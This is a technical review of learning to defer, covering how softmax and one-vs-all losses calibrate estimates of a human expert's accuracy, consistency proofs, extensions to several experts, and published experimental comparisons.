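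Several standard methods extend this idea to the whole range of estimates. Each fits a simple function, called a calibration map, that turns a model's confidence into a corrected probability. Temperature scaling divides the score by a constant $T$ before applying the sigmoid. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with a slope and an intercept. Isotonic regression fits any non-decreasing function, so it can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the estimates. However, it overfits more easily, according to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025).

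Verma and Nalisnick wrote that they knew of no general procedure for fitting such a map in learning to defer. They gave two reasons: the estimate has an unlimited range, and the softmax makes each output depend on all the scores. The second reason matters when correcting all the outputs at once. For instance, dividing the class scores by a temperature changes the sum in the denominator of $\hat a$, which also changes the estimate for the expert.

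Neither reason rules out correcting the estimate of the expert's accuracy alone. The validation data record whether the expert was right or wrong on each image. The raw estimate $\hat a$ is one number per image, and a calibration map can take any real number as input. The map that returns the expert's true success rate at each value of $\hat a$ is calibrated by definition, even if some values of $\hat a$ are as high as 4.

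Suppose the network in the first simulation gave a deferral output of 0.55 on the classes the expert knows better and 0.17 on the others. The raw estimates would be 1.22 and 0.20, and the true accuracies are 0.75 and 0.20. Platt scaling on the logarithm of the estimate uses

$$\tilde a=\sigma(A\log\hat a+B),$$

and with $A\approx1.37$ and $B\approx0.82$ it returns the correct accuracy for both groups. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the validation set in the simulation contained 5,000, ample for fitting two numbers. It is better to fit the map to the raw estimates than to the clipped ones, because after clipping it has to assign the same value to every image that was above one.

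Temperature scaling does not work here because, without the intercept $B$, it maps an estimate of one to $\sigma(0)=0.5$ at every temperature, although a perfect expert should have an estimate of one. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limit for language models that state their confidence in their own answers. For one model, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Isotonic regression was about as accurate as Platt scaling, but it merged an average of 20.2 confidence levels into 5.3, which leaves fewer thresholds for deferring.

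A map whose only input is the raw estimate gives the same output for all images with the same raw estimate. If the expert is right 95% of the time on half of the images with $\hat a=1.2$ and 55% of the time on the other half, the map gives 0.75 for all of them, which is calibrated but doesn't match the expert's accuracy on either half. The map may also be miscalibrated on the deferred images alone, because it averages over all images with the same raw estimate, including those that are not deferred.

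Recalibration need not affect the system's accuracy, because the system can keep its original deferral rule and report the corrected estimate next to each decision. Using the corrected estimate in the comparison with the class probabilities would change some decisions. Verma and Nalisnick did this with their one-vs-all model, and temperature scaling the estimate of expert accuracy slightly improved system accuracy. They did not report the same test for the softmax model, and no published study appears to have measured that model's calibration error after Platt scaling or isotonic regression.

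A separate model can also estimate the expert's accuracy from the full input. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, cite the miscalibration of the softmax loss and use such a model for fraud detection with nine simulated analysts. They train it with the log loss to predict whether an analyst will be right, given the case and the analyst's index. It needs only one analyst's answer per case. Their system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the baselines, but it also assigned cases under limits on each analyst's workload, so the figure does not isolate the benefit of better estimates.

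## 2022: the one-vs-all deferral loss

Verma and Nalisnick responded to the invalid softmax estimates with a new loss that trains a separate yes-or-no estimator for each class and one more for whether the expert is right. The estimate of the expert's accuracy comes from a sigmoid, so it cannot exceed one. In the comparisons published in 2022 and 2023 by them and by Cao and colleagues, this estimate was better calibrated than the clipped softmax estimate. However, the class probabilities, which the system compares with the expert's accuracy, no longer have to sum to one.

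### What the loss trains each score to do

One-vs-all is an old method for building a classifier with many classes out of two-class ones. One estimator learns to tell benign moles from everything else, another to tell melanomas from everything else, and so on, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Verma and Nalisnick added an estimator for the expert. Their model has the same scores $g_1,\dots,g_K$ and $g_\perp$ as the softmax model, and it also defers when $g_\perp$ is the highest. Only the loss differs. With the log loss for every estimator, the one-vs-all loss on a training example $(x,y,m)$ is

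$$L=-\log\sigma(g_y)-\sum_{k\neq y}\log\big(1-\sigma(g_k)\big)-\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\log\sigma(g_\perp)-\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\log\big(1-\sigma(g_\perp)\big).$$

The paper writes it with the logistic loss $\phi(u)=\log(1+\exp(-u))$, which is the same thing, since $-\log\sigma(u)=\phi(u)$ and $-\log(1-\sigma(u))=\phi(-u)$.

The class terms raise the score of the true label and lower the scores of all other labels, regardless of the expert's answer. The deferral terms raise $g_\perp$ when the expert is right and lower it when the expert is wrong. The softmax loss has no deferral term for an expert's mistake, so $g_\perp$ falls only indirectly, because increasing the true label's share reduces the others.

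The derivative of the loss with respect to $g_\perp$ is $\sigma(g_\perp)-1$ when the expert is right and $\sigma(g_\perp)$ when the expert is wrong. At an estimate of 0.9, each mistake therefore lowers the score nine times as much as each correct answer raises it. These changes cancel out if the expert is wrong on one in ten images with that estimate, so that the estimate equals the expert's accuracy on them.

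### The minimizer

At a fixed input $x$, the label is $k$ with probability $\eta_k$ and the expert is right with probability $a$. The expected loss is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[-\eta_k\log\sigma(g_k)-(1-\eta_k)\log\big(1-\sigma(g_k)\big)\Big]-a\log\sigma(g_\perp)-(1-a)\log\big(1-\sigma(g_\perp)\big).$$

Each score appears in its own part of the sum and nowhere else. The derivatives are

$$\sigma(g_k)-\eta_k\quad\text{for class }k,\qquad \sigma(g_\perp)-a\quad\text{for deferring}.$$

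Each part is convex, so for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 the minimum is at

$$\sigma(g_k)=\eta_k,\qquad \sigma(g_\perp)=a.$$

The scores themselves are the log odds, $g_k=\log\frac{\eta_k}{1-\eta_k}$ and $g_\perp=\log\frac{a}{1-a}$.

In the example with $\eta=(0.8,\,0.2)$ and $a=0.6$, the scores are $\log 4\approx1.39$ for "benign", $-1.39$ for "malignant" and $\log 1.5\approx0.41$ for deferring. "Benign" has the highest score, so the system answers. If the dermatologist were right 90% of the time, the deferral score $g_\perp$ would be $\log 9\approx2.20$ and the system would defer.

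The one-vs-all loss does not have the softmax loss's divisor of $1+a$, as the same 100 images show. The estimator for "benign" is trained on 80 positive and 20 negative examples, and the estimator for the expert on 60 and 40. Each divides its counts by 100, whereas the softmax divided all its counts by 160. The expert's sigmoid output is therefore a direct estimate of the expert's accuracy, and an error of 0.01 in the output changes the estimate by 0.01.

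The one-vs-all loss also penalizes overestimates more heavily than the softmax loss does. Suppose the expert's accuracy is 0.75, the network's estimate is 0.85, and its class probabilities are exactly right. The expected one-vs-all loss is 0.034 above its minimum, while the expected softmax loss is 0.003 above its own. For small errors, the ratio of the one-vs-all penalty to the softmax penalty is $(1+a)/(1-a)$, which is 4 for an expert with accuracy 0.6 and 19 for one with accuracy 0.9. The difference matters because real networks stop short of the minimum. A model that could store separate scores for every group of identical images would recover the observed 60 out of 100 under either loss.

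Verma and Nalisnick found no need for a weight like Mozannar and Sontag's $\alpha$, although one could apply it to the class terms wherever the expert is right. The estimate of the expert's accuracy would remain correct at every $\alpha$, because the deferral terms do not change. The class estimates would become

$$\sigma(g_k)=\eta_k\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)s_k}{1-(1-\alpha)a},$$

where $s_k$ is again the probability that the expert is right when the true label is $k$. For a dermatologist who is right on 70% of benign lesions and 20% of malignant ones, $\alpha=0$ lowers the estimate for "benign" from 0.8 to 0.6. That ties with the dermatologist's accuracy of 0.6, although the system should clearly answer. So the weight can spoil the decisions here while leaving the expert's estimate intact.

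### The consistency proof

Mozannar and Sontag proved consistency by setting the derivatives of the softmax loss to zero. Each of those equations contains all the scores, so together they show how the deferral score compares with the class scores. Verma and Nalisnick point out that differentiating the one-vs-all loss with respect to one score removes all the others. They therefore proved consistency with error-correcting output codes, a general technique for splitting a multiclass problem into binary ones.

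The technique starts from a coding matrix with one row for each label and one column for each binary problem. An entry of $+1$ means that the answer to the column's question is yes when the row's label is the true one. With two classes and an expert who answered "benign", the matrix is:

| True label | Is it benign? | Is it malignant? | Is the expert right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| benign | +1 | −1 | +1 |
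| malignant | −1 | +1 | −1 |

If the expert answered "malignant", the signs in the last column would be reversed. Because the signs depend on the expert's answer, Verma describes the construction as a set of matrices and calls this the main insight. The one-vs-all loss applies a binary loss to each column and adds up the results.

The theorem covers any strictly proper composite binary loss, which means that the score with the lowest expected loss is a strictly increasing function of the true probability and can be converted back into it. This function is the log odds for the log loss, half the log odds for the exponential loss, and $2p-1$ for squared error. All $K+1$ binary problems use the same function, so the highest score belongs to the highest of the probabilities $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ and $a$, and the system defers exactly when deferring is optimal.

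The proof fails without this condition. In the example, the hinge loss would give both "benign" and deferring a score of 1, because both probabilities are above one half, so the system could not rank the option with probability 0.8 above the one with 0.6.

The printed proof has four cases, depending on whether any class score is positive and whether the deferral score is positive. A positive score means a probability above one half, which at most one class can have. If no score is positive, the paper only remarks that traditional one-vs-all classifiers would answer "none of the above". The thesis adds that the scores still correspond to the right probabilities, which completes the proof for this case. For instance, with $\eta=(0.40,\,0.35,\,0.25)$ and $a=0.45$, all four scores are negative, but the deferral score of $-0.20$ is the highest, so the system correctly defers.

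For the log loss, the separate derivatives are enough for a direct proof, since each determines one probability and the log odds preserve the order of the probabilities. The coding matrix extends the result to the other losses. Consistency also requires that a model close to the minimum loss makes close to the fewest possible errors. For the log loss, this follows from Pinsker's inequality, which implies that an estimate $q$ of a probability $p$ has an expected loss at least $2(q-p)^2$ above the minimum. If the total expected loss at an input is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the system's error rate there is within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the best possible. An excess loss of 0.01 could therefore reduce accuracy by at most ten percentage points.

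The guarantee again assumes a model that can represent any function. The one-vs-all loss, like the softmax loss before it, did not lead to a good classifier and rejector on the linear problem of Mozannar and colleagues.

### Calibration in the 2022 experiments

Verma and Nalisnick compared the two losses on CIFAR-10 with the same network and training settings, and averaged the results over six random seeds. With the expert who is right 75% of the time on five classes, the one-vs-all estimate had a calibration error of 3.01%, against 7.58% for the clipped softmax estimate. A constant estimate equal to the expert's average accuracy would have an even lower calibration error, but the one-vs-all estimates of the expert's risk also peaked near the true risks of 0.25 and 0.8, with no false peak at zero.

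The experiment that tested the deferral output as a stand-in also included the one-vs-all estimate. The useful expert in the table is the one who always recognizes seven classes, and the random expert guesses on all ten. The figures are calibration errors for the expert's accuracy:

| Labels | Expert | One-vs-all | Softmax, inverted | Deferral output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real | useful | 1.68% | 3.32% | 37.15% |
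| real | random | 0.68% | 3.72% | 2.83% |
| random | useful | 2.05% | 2.07% | 39.06% |
| random | random | 0.53% | 0.97% | 0.04% |

The one-vs-all estimate has the lowest error except when both the labels and the expert are random. In that case, the softmax model's raw deferral output has the lowest error, partly by luck. Its measured error is only 0.04 percentage points, but even the ideal deferral output is 0.9 points too low for an expert who is right 10% of the time, and chance alone typically shifts the expert's observed accuracy on 10,000 test images by about 0.3 points.

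One-vs-all improves most on the inverted softmax estimate when the labels are real. When the labels are random and the expert is useful, the two are practically equal. This fits the explanation that uncertainty about the class distorts the softmax estimate, because the class scores are in its denominator. With random labels, the network should be equally unsure about every image, so the denominator should vary little.

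### The skin lesion study

The HAM10000 experiment used a more realistic expert, the eight-layer network that stood in for a dermatologist. The deferring system, a 34-layer network, saw the images but not the patients' details. Verma and Nalisnick used 60% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

The dermatologist was 74% accurate overall. Accuracy was 95% on benign moles but only 21% on melanomas and 6% on dermatofibromas, which are harmless skin growths. The overall figure would be dangerously misleading for a patient with melanoma, so estimates for individual images are valuable here.

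The Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of the expert's risk was $8.02\pm1.37$ for one-vs-all and $26.72\pm1.77$ for the clipped softmax estimates. The difference is far larger than the stated uncertainty. However, Verma and Nalisnick do not explain how they determined the true risk, which they specified in advance for the CIFAR-10 expert but not for this one. They may have used the probability that the expert's network assigned to the correct diagnosis.

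### Accuracy

Verma and Nalisnick state in their abstract that the better calibration does not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they tested an expert who is right 70% of the time on between two and eight classes and guesses on the rest. The one-vs-all system was slightly more accurate in every setting. They also compared the classifiers on the images each system kept, and one-vs-all had its largest advantage when the system kept only 20% to 30% of all images. They conjecture that this is due to its better calibration.

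They also measured accuracy on HAM10000, on tweets labelled for hate speech, and on 10,000 galaxy images from the Galaxy Zoo project. All the experts were simulated. The dermatologist was the network described above, and the expert answers for tweets and galaxies were drawn at random from a model of the expert. The comparison included three other methods, among them one by Okati and colleagues that trains the classifier for a given limit on deferrals. One-vs-all had the lowest error on tweets and galaxies and was competitive on skin lesions. The results are in plots, which span error rates of roughly 10% to 18% for tweets, 18% to 24% for galaxies and 20% to 26% for lesions.

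These tests limited the share of cases that the system could defer. Verma and Nalisnick chose which cases to defer by sorting them on the highest class output minus the deferral output. For the softmax model, this can produce the wrong order even at the exact minimum of the loss. Suppose the expert's accuracy is 0.95 on one image and 0.50 on another, and the highest class probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20. Deferring reduces the expected error by 0.35 on the first image and 0.30 on the second, but the softmax outputs differ by only 0.18 on the first and by 0.20 on the second, so the system defers the second image before the first. Sorting by the recovered probabilities would have avoided this, so part of the advantage of one-vs-all when deferral is limited may come from the sorting rule.

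Cao and colleagues later tested both losses independently, with five runs each. Besides the simulated experts on CIFAR-100 and the human ones for tweets and ImageNet-16H, they used CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with human labels. A selection of their results:

| Data and expert | ECE, softmax | ECE, one-vs-all | System error, softmax | System error, one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
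| CIFAR-100, 94% accurate on 40 classes | 9.2% | 6.8% | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 75% accurate on 60 classes | 18.7% | 6.1% | 24.1% | 22.8% |
| Tweets | 4.0% | 1.7% | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 95 | 22.9% | 11.6% | 15.1% | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-10H | 6.6% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The one-vs-all estimate was better calibrated in all ten settings tested, which include a second noise level and four more experts on CIFAR-100. Its error on ImageNet-16H was still large, at 11.6%. The sigmoid keeps the estimate below one, but it can still give 0.95 for an expert who is right 80% of the time.

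The claim about accuracy had less support. One-vs-all had a higher system error than the softmax loss in five of the six CIFAR-100 settings and on tweets, where Verma and Nalisnick had found it better. The differences were at most 1.3 percentage points and mostly within the variation between runs. The two clearest differences, on tweets and with the 94% expert who knew 40 classes, favoured the softmax loss.

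When deferrals are unlimited, systems with similar error rates can defer at very different rates. On CIFAR-10H, the softmax system classified only 41% of the images itself, while the one-vs-all system classified 93%. When Cao and colleagues allowed at most 10% of the images to go to the expert, the softmax system's error rate rose to 50%, while the one-vs-all system's stayed at 4%.

### Class estimates that do not sum to one

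At the exact minimum, the one-vs-all class estimates equal $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ and therefore sum to one. In a trained network they may not, because each class has its own sigmoid. For example, two classes can both have estimates above 0.5, which is impossible for true class probabilities. Verma and Nalisnick call the lack of normalized class probabilities the foremost downside of their method.

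Class estimates that add up to more than 1 can affect the decision to defer. Suppose the system estimates 0.7 and 0.6 for two diagnoses and 0.65 for the expert. It answers, because 0.7 is the highest. If the class estimates were divided by their sum of 1.3, they would be 0.54 and 0.46, and the system would defer. If these rescaled values are correct, answering has an error rate of 0.46, compared with 0.35 for deferring. But the true probabilities might instead be 0.7 and 0.3, and then answering is right and rescaling would cause the mistake. We can tell from the sum that at least one estimate is too high, but not which one.

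A sum below one can have the opposite effect. If the estimates are 0.45 and 0.35 for the two diagnoses and 0.5 for the expert's accuracy, the system defers. But the more likely diagnosis must have a probability of at least one half, so predicting it may well be more accurate than deferring to the expert.

Softmax class probabilities always sum to one, but they were no better calibrated than one-vs-all probabilities in the 2022 tests. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the useful expert and real labels, the calibration error of the classifier's confidence in its top class was 7.92% for softmax and 6.92% for one-vs-all. The one-vs-all estimate of the expert's accuracy had an error of only 1.68%, so the classifier's confidence was the less reliable of the two estimates. One can recalibrate that confidence on held-out data under either loss.

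Separate estimates also limit what a user can do with the probabilities. A doctor can still read the estimated chance of melanoma from its own sigmoid, but adding the estimates for several cancers to get the chance of any cancer may give a number above one. Verma and Nalisnick consider this limitation acceptable because it is nearly impossible in practice to calibrate a whole list of class probabilities, so that among all images with the same list, each label occurs with its stated frequency. Their defence is reasonable for someone who needs only the top class, but less so for a doctor weighing several possible diagnoses.

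In the thesis, Verma measured how often two class estimates both exceed 0.5. The test used DirtyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes artificial images with more than one valid label, and an expert who is perfect on the clear digits and guesses on the ambiguous ones. Two estimates exceeded 0.5 on about 1% of the test images, and on 0.4% of images from NotMNIST, which is unlike the training data. Verma concludes that the trained system largely respects the laws of probability. But the test detects only the most obvious violations. Three estimates of 0.45 sum to 1.35 without any of them exceeding 0.5, and a sum that is too low always goes undetected.

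### Rare classes and small data sets

Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all classifiers might perform poorly when data are scarce or some classes are much rarer than others. They cite a 2004 study by Rifkin and Klautau, which found that these classifiers generally work as well as other methods. Verma and Nalisnick's own experiments did not vary the amount of data or the class balance.

The structure of the loss suggests that scarce data should harm the class estimates before the estimate of the expert's accuracy, unless the expert is almost always right or almost always wrong. With 100 equally common classes and 2,000 training images, each class estimator has only 20 positive examples, and 99 negatives for every positive. The estimator for the expert trains on every image, and its examples are more balanced, since a dermatologist with an accuracy of 74% gives about three correct answers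 for every mistake. The slightly higher system errors that Cao and colleagues found on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, are compatible with this, but they did not test the cause.

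## 2022 and 2023: several experts and errors that spread between their estimates

A clinic with several dermatologists has to decide whether to refer an image to one of them, and to which one, so it needs an estimate of each dermatologist's accuracy. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *On the Calibration of Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended the softmax and one-vs-all losses to multiple experts. Their 2023 paper, *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, gave full consistency proofs for both. The softmax estimates share a denominator, so a single error can distort all of them. The one-vs-all estimates are not linked in this way and were better calibrated in the 2023 tests, but the softmax system was more accurate in the largest simulated pool of experts.

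### The softmax loss with several experts

The model now has a deferral score $g_{\perp,j}$ for each of the $J$ experts as well as the $K$ class scores, and one softmax turns all $K+J$ scores into shares. If $m_j$ is expert $j$'s answer, the loss is

$$L=-\log p_y(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}\{m_j=y\}\log p_{\perp,j}(x).$$

Each expert who is right adds a term to the loss, so an image that three experts get right contributes four terms, including the one for its true label. The system picks the label or expert with the highest score.

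In the expected loss, the class terms have total weight 1 and the deferral terms have total weight $A=\sum_j a_j$. The minimum follows as it did for one expert:

$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+A},\qquad p_{\perp,j}=\frac{a_j}{1+A}.$$

The loss is consistent for the same reason as with one expert. (The appendix of the 2023 paper prints $1-A$ in the denominator. This must be a slip, because accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 would then give negative shares.)

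Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, showed that this loss belongs to a family built by replacing the log loss with other multiclass losses. They also showed that, with an unrestricted model and the log loss, if training leaves the expected loss $\varepsilon$ above its minimum, the system's error rate is at most $\sqrt2\,(J+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ above its own minimum. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, this bound is 0.03 with one expert and 0.30 with twenty. These are worst cases, so actual errors need not grow this fast with the number of experts.

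At the minimum, the deferral outputs add up to $A/(1+A)$, which leaves $1/(1+A)$ for the classes. Dividing an expert's output by this remainder gives the expert's accuracy:

$$a_j=\frac{p_{\perp,j}}{1-\sum_{i=1}^{J}p_{\perp,i}}.$$

With $J=1$, this is the formula that gave Verma and Nalisnick estimates above one, and the general version has the same defect. An estimate exceeds one whenever the expert's output is larger than the sum of the class outputs. With one expert, this requires an output above 0.5. With twenty experts who are each right 70% of the time, the class outputs should sum to only 0.067, so an expert output of 0.07 can be enough.

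### How one error reaches every estimate

Suppose one dermatologist is right on 80% of images like this one and another on 60%. The total weight is $1+0.8+0.6=2.4$, so the deferral outputs should be 0.333 and 0.25, leaving 0.417 for the classes. Now suppose the first output drifts to 0.40 while the second stays at 0.25. Only 0.35 is left for the classes, and the estimates become

$$\hat a_1=\frac{0.40}{0.35}\approx1.14,\qquad \hat a_2=\frac{0.25}{0.35}\approx0.71.$$

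The estimate of the second dermatologist's accuracy has risen from 0.60 to 0.71, even though the dermatologist is no better than before and the second output is still exactly right.

Verma and colleagues conclude that a miscalibrated output for one expert will probably distort the estimates for the others. Writing the estimate in terms of the scores shows when this happens:

$$\hat a_j=\frac{\exp(g_{\perp,j})}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(g_k)}.$$

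The other experts' scores cancel out of each estimate, but all the estimates share the sum over the classes. In the example, the first output grew and the classes' share shrank, which raised the second estimate. If only the first deferral score had been too high, the softmax would have shrunk everything else in proportion, to 0.225 for the second dermatologist and 0.375 for the classes. The first estimate would then be 1.07, but the second would still be $0.225/0.375=0.60$. So only errors in the class scores spread, for instance on an image whose label the network is unsure about. They multiply every expert's estimate by the same factor.

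The same error in the softmax outputs also distorts the accuracy estimates more when there are more experts. Suppose every expert is right 70% of the time, and 0.01 of the softmax probability shifts from the classes to the experts, split equally among them. Each expert's estimated accuracy then rises from 0.70 to 0.74 with four experts, and to 0.83 with twenty.

### The one-vs-all loss with several experts

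The one-vs-all loss gets one more yes-or-no estimator for each additional expert:

$$L=-\log\sigma(g_y)-\sum_{k\neq y}\log\big(1-\sigma(g_k)\big)-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{m_j=y\}\log\sigma(g_{\perp,j})+\mathbf{1}\{m_j\neq y\}\log\big(1-\sigma(g_{\perp,j})\big)\Big].$$

As with one expert, the minimum is at $\sigma(g_{\perp,j})=a_j$. The deferral scores for the two dermatologists should therefore be 1.39 and 0.41, which give estimates of 0.80 and 0.60. If the first score drifts to 1.73, the first estimate rises to 0.85 and the second stays at 0.60. Neither estimate depends on the class scores.

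In practice the estimates are not fully independent, because one network computes all the scores. Verma and colleagues used the same network for every pool size and added only output units. A change in the shared weights that improves the estimate for one expert can therefore worsen the estimate for another. *When More Experts Hurt* reports that the classifier also gets worse in larger pools under both losses.

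### Simulations on CIFAR-10

In their first 2023 simulation, Verma and colleagues used 4 to 20 copies of an expert who is right 70% of the time on five of the ten classes and guesses on the rest. Because the system consults only one expert per image, extra copies cannot improve the best possible decision, but they do change the softmax outputs. On the five classes the expert knows better, the share left for the class outputs should fall from 0.26 with four copies to 0.07 with twenty.

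The average calibration error across experts stayed at about 2% for one-vs-all as the pool grew. For softmax it was about 4.5%, even after Verma and colleagues capped the estimates at one.

The 2022 workshop paper used pools of one to eight experts who were always right on five classes. The softmax loss's calibration error tended to grow as experts were added, apart from a dip with the second expert, while the one-vs-all loss's error was roughly stable. Verma and colleagues also tried specialists who each knew a different pair of classes. One-vs-all was again clearly better calibrated, so the softmax errors do not depend on redundant experts.

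Another simulation tested whether errors spread between experts' estimates. One of four experts always guessed, while the other three improved together from 20% to 95% accuracy on five classes. The one-vs-all estimate of the guesser's accuracy remained good throughout. The softmax calibration error for the guesser rose as the other three became more accurate, except for a dip at 80%.

Under the softmax loss, the other experts can affect the guesser's estimate in two ways, through the class scores in its denominator and through the shared network. The one-vs-all model also had a shared network, but its estimate for the guesser hardly changed, which suggests that the effect under softmax comes mainly through the class scores.

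The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the workshop paper, the softmax error for the guesser rose above 40%. In the 2023 paper, the plotted errors range from roughly 0.5% to 2.5%, although the two descriptions of the experiment are nearly the same. A guesser on CIFAR-10 is right 10% of the time, so an error of 40% means the average estimate was around 40% or 50%. That would badly mislead a user, whereas an error of 2% would hardly matter. Verma and colleagues do not explain why the errors differ between the two papers.

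### Hate speech, skin lesions and galaxies

Verma and colleagues also trained systems on the tweets, skin lesions and galaxy images from the single-expert study, with pools that grew from two to ten experts. The experts added later were mostly better than the earlier ones. For tweets and galaxies, they made experts from the human labels in the data, for example by flipping an answer with a set probability or replacing it with a guess. The lesion experts included specialists in a single diagnosis, and the last two added were experienced dermatologists who were right 80% of the time. That figure was based on a clinical study in which dermatologists using a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, were right 75% to 84% of the time.

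One-vs-all had the lowest calibration error on all three data sets. Its accuracy was similar to softmax's on tweets and notably higher on lesions and galaxies. On those two, the softmax system sometimes did worse than a classifier with no experts, but the one-vs-all system never did. Verma and colleagues suggest that better calibration may be the reason.

The comparison included an earlier method by Hemmer and colleagues, which gives the classifier and the experts weights that sum to one and follows whichever has the largest weight. Its calibration was extremely poor. Verma and colleagues state that its loss is inconsistent, but their printed proof changes the data distribution along with the tolerance, so it does not quite establish this. A simpler example shows the inconsistency. Suppose an image gives no information about which of two labels is right, and the expert is right 70% of the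 time on either label. The loss is lowest with a weight of 0.4 on the expert and 0.6 on the classifier, so the classifier answers and is wrong half the time, although deferring would reduce the error rate to 30%.

### Better calibration without better accuracy

The simulation with copies does not fit the suggestion that better calibration explains higher accuracy. With 20 copies, the softmax system was more accurate than one-vs-all, although its calibration error was still about twice as high. One-vs-all was more accurate only in smaller pools, of up to 12 experts according to the paper's text and up to 16 according to a figure caption.

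Later comparisons of the same two losses differ on which is more accurate. The table gives system error rates, with the last two rows from Montreuil and colleagues and the others from *When More Experts Hurt*. The redundant experts are built so that whenever a weaker one is right, all the stronger ones are right too.

| Data and experts | Pool size | Softmax | One-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, simulated animal specialists | 4 | 18.5% | 19.5% |
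| CIFAR-100, simulated animal specialists | 20 | 21.1% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet, simulated dog specialists | 4 | 42.7% | 45.8% |
| ImageNet, simulated dog specialists | 20 | 48.0% | 66.6% |
| Chaoyang tissue images, human experts | 2 | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Chaoyang tissue images, human experts | 8 | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, simulated redundant experts | 8 | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10, simulated redundant experts | 32 | 28.8% | 12.0% |

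Softmax is far ahead with 20 dog specialists and far behind with 32 redundant experts. The order varies even on CIFAR-10, where Verma and colleagues found softmax ahead with 20 copies of one expert. The studies used different experts and training, and any of these differences could matter more than the calibration of the estimates.

A low calibration error for the experts is therefore weak evidence that a system is accurate. It measures neither how good the classifier is, which answers many of the images, nor whether the system picks the right expert. For example, an error in the class scores inflates all the softmax estimates by the same factor, which can cause needless deferrals but never changes which expert has the highest estimate.

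Suppose the classifier is useless and there are two experts, each always right on a different five of ten equally common classes and guessing on the rest. Each expert is right on 55% of images overall. A system that always estimates 0.55 for both is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates give no basis for choosing between them, so it is right 55% of the time. A system whose estimates are all 30% too low estimates 0.70 for each expert on the classes that expert knows and 0.07 on the others. Its calibration error is 16.5%, but it sends every image to the expert who knows the answer.

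## 2023: the symmetry of the loss as the cause

When Verma and Nalisnick found estimates of expert accuracy above one, they wrote that "the problem lies in the softmax parameterization". Cao and colleagues disagreed in 2023. They pointed out that the 2020 loss is only one way of using a softmax, and showed that losses without a softmax have the same defect if they treat deferring as just another class. By their account, the one-vs-all loss of 2022 avoids the defect because it handles deferring differently from the classes, and using sigmoids would not have been enough on its own.

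### A recipe for deferral losses

The argument relies on a recipe that Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, gave for turning ordinary classification losses into deferral losses. Let $\phi(g,i)$ be a loss for classifying among $K+1$ options, where $g$ is the list of scores and $i$ the correct option. The deferral loss built from this base loss is

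$$L_\phi=\phi(g,y)+\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,\phi(g,\perp).$$

The loss on each example is the base loss for its true label plus, if the expert is right, the base loss for deferring, as if "defer" were a second correct label. When the base loss is $\phi(g,i)=-\log p_i$, this is the 2020 loss. Charusaie and colleagues derived this construction from Mozannar and Sontag's general loss with costs, and any consistent multiclass loss can serve as the base loss.

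Their consistency proof rewrites the expected loss at an input $x$ as

$$\sum_k\eta_k\,\phi(g,k)+a\,\phi(g,\perp)=(1+a)\Big[\sum_k q_k\,\phi(g,k)+q_\perp\,\phi(g,\perp)\Big],$$

$$q_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+a},\qquad q_\perp=\frac{a}{1+a}.$$

The bracket is the expected loss of a classification problem with $K+1$ classes, whose probabilities are the $q$'s. If the base loss is consistent for classification, minimizing the bracket gives the highest score to the option with the largest $q$. As with the 2020 loss, the shared divisor does not change which option is largest, so the system decides correctly.

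The $q$'s are the shares that the softmax learns under the 2020 loss, but the derivation does not involve a softmax. Charusaie and colleagues give a squared-error loss as one example, and its raw outputs tend directly to the $q$'s. Inverting the output for deferring can therefore give estimates above one with this loss too.

### Symmetric losses and a test case

A base loss is symmetric if rearranging the scores rearranges the losses in the same way, that is, if $P\phi(g)=\phi(Pg)$ for every permutation $P$, where $\phi(g)$ is the list of losses for the $K+1$ options. For example, swapping the scores for "benign" and deferring also swaps their losses and leaves the loss for "malignant" unchanged. The log loss of a softmax, the focal loss (a variant that gives less weight to easy examples) and the ordinary one-vs-all loss for $K+1$ classes are all symmetric.

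The ordinary one-vs-all loss is a good test case because it contains no softmax:

$$\phi(g,i)=-\log\sigma(g_i)-\sum_{j\neq i}\log\big(1-\sigma(g_j)\big),$$

where $j$ runs over the classes and deferring. Suppose we put it into the recipe and follow the deferral score. The true label is never "defer", so $\phi(g,y)$ contains the term $-\log(1-\sigma(g_\perp))$ for every example, whether the expert is right or wrong. When the expert is right, $\phi(g,\perp)$ adds $-\log\sigma(g_\perp)$. The part of the expected loss that depends on $g_\perp$ is therefore

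$$-\log\big(1-\sigma(g_\perp)\big)-a\log\sigma(g_\perp),$$

and its derivative is $(1+a)\,\sigma(g_\perp)-a$. The minimum is at

$$\sigma(g_\perp)=\frac{a}{1+a}.$$

In the example, the dermatologist is right on 60 of the 100 identical images. The estimator for deferring gets all 100 images as negative examples and those 60 again as positive examples, so it learns $60/160=0.375$. Each class estimator gets 60 additional negative examples and learns $\eta_k/(1+a)$.

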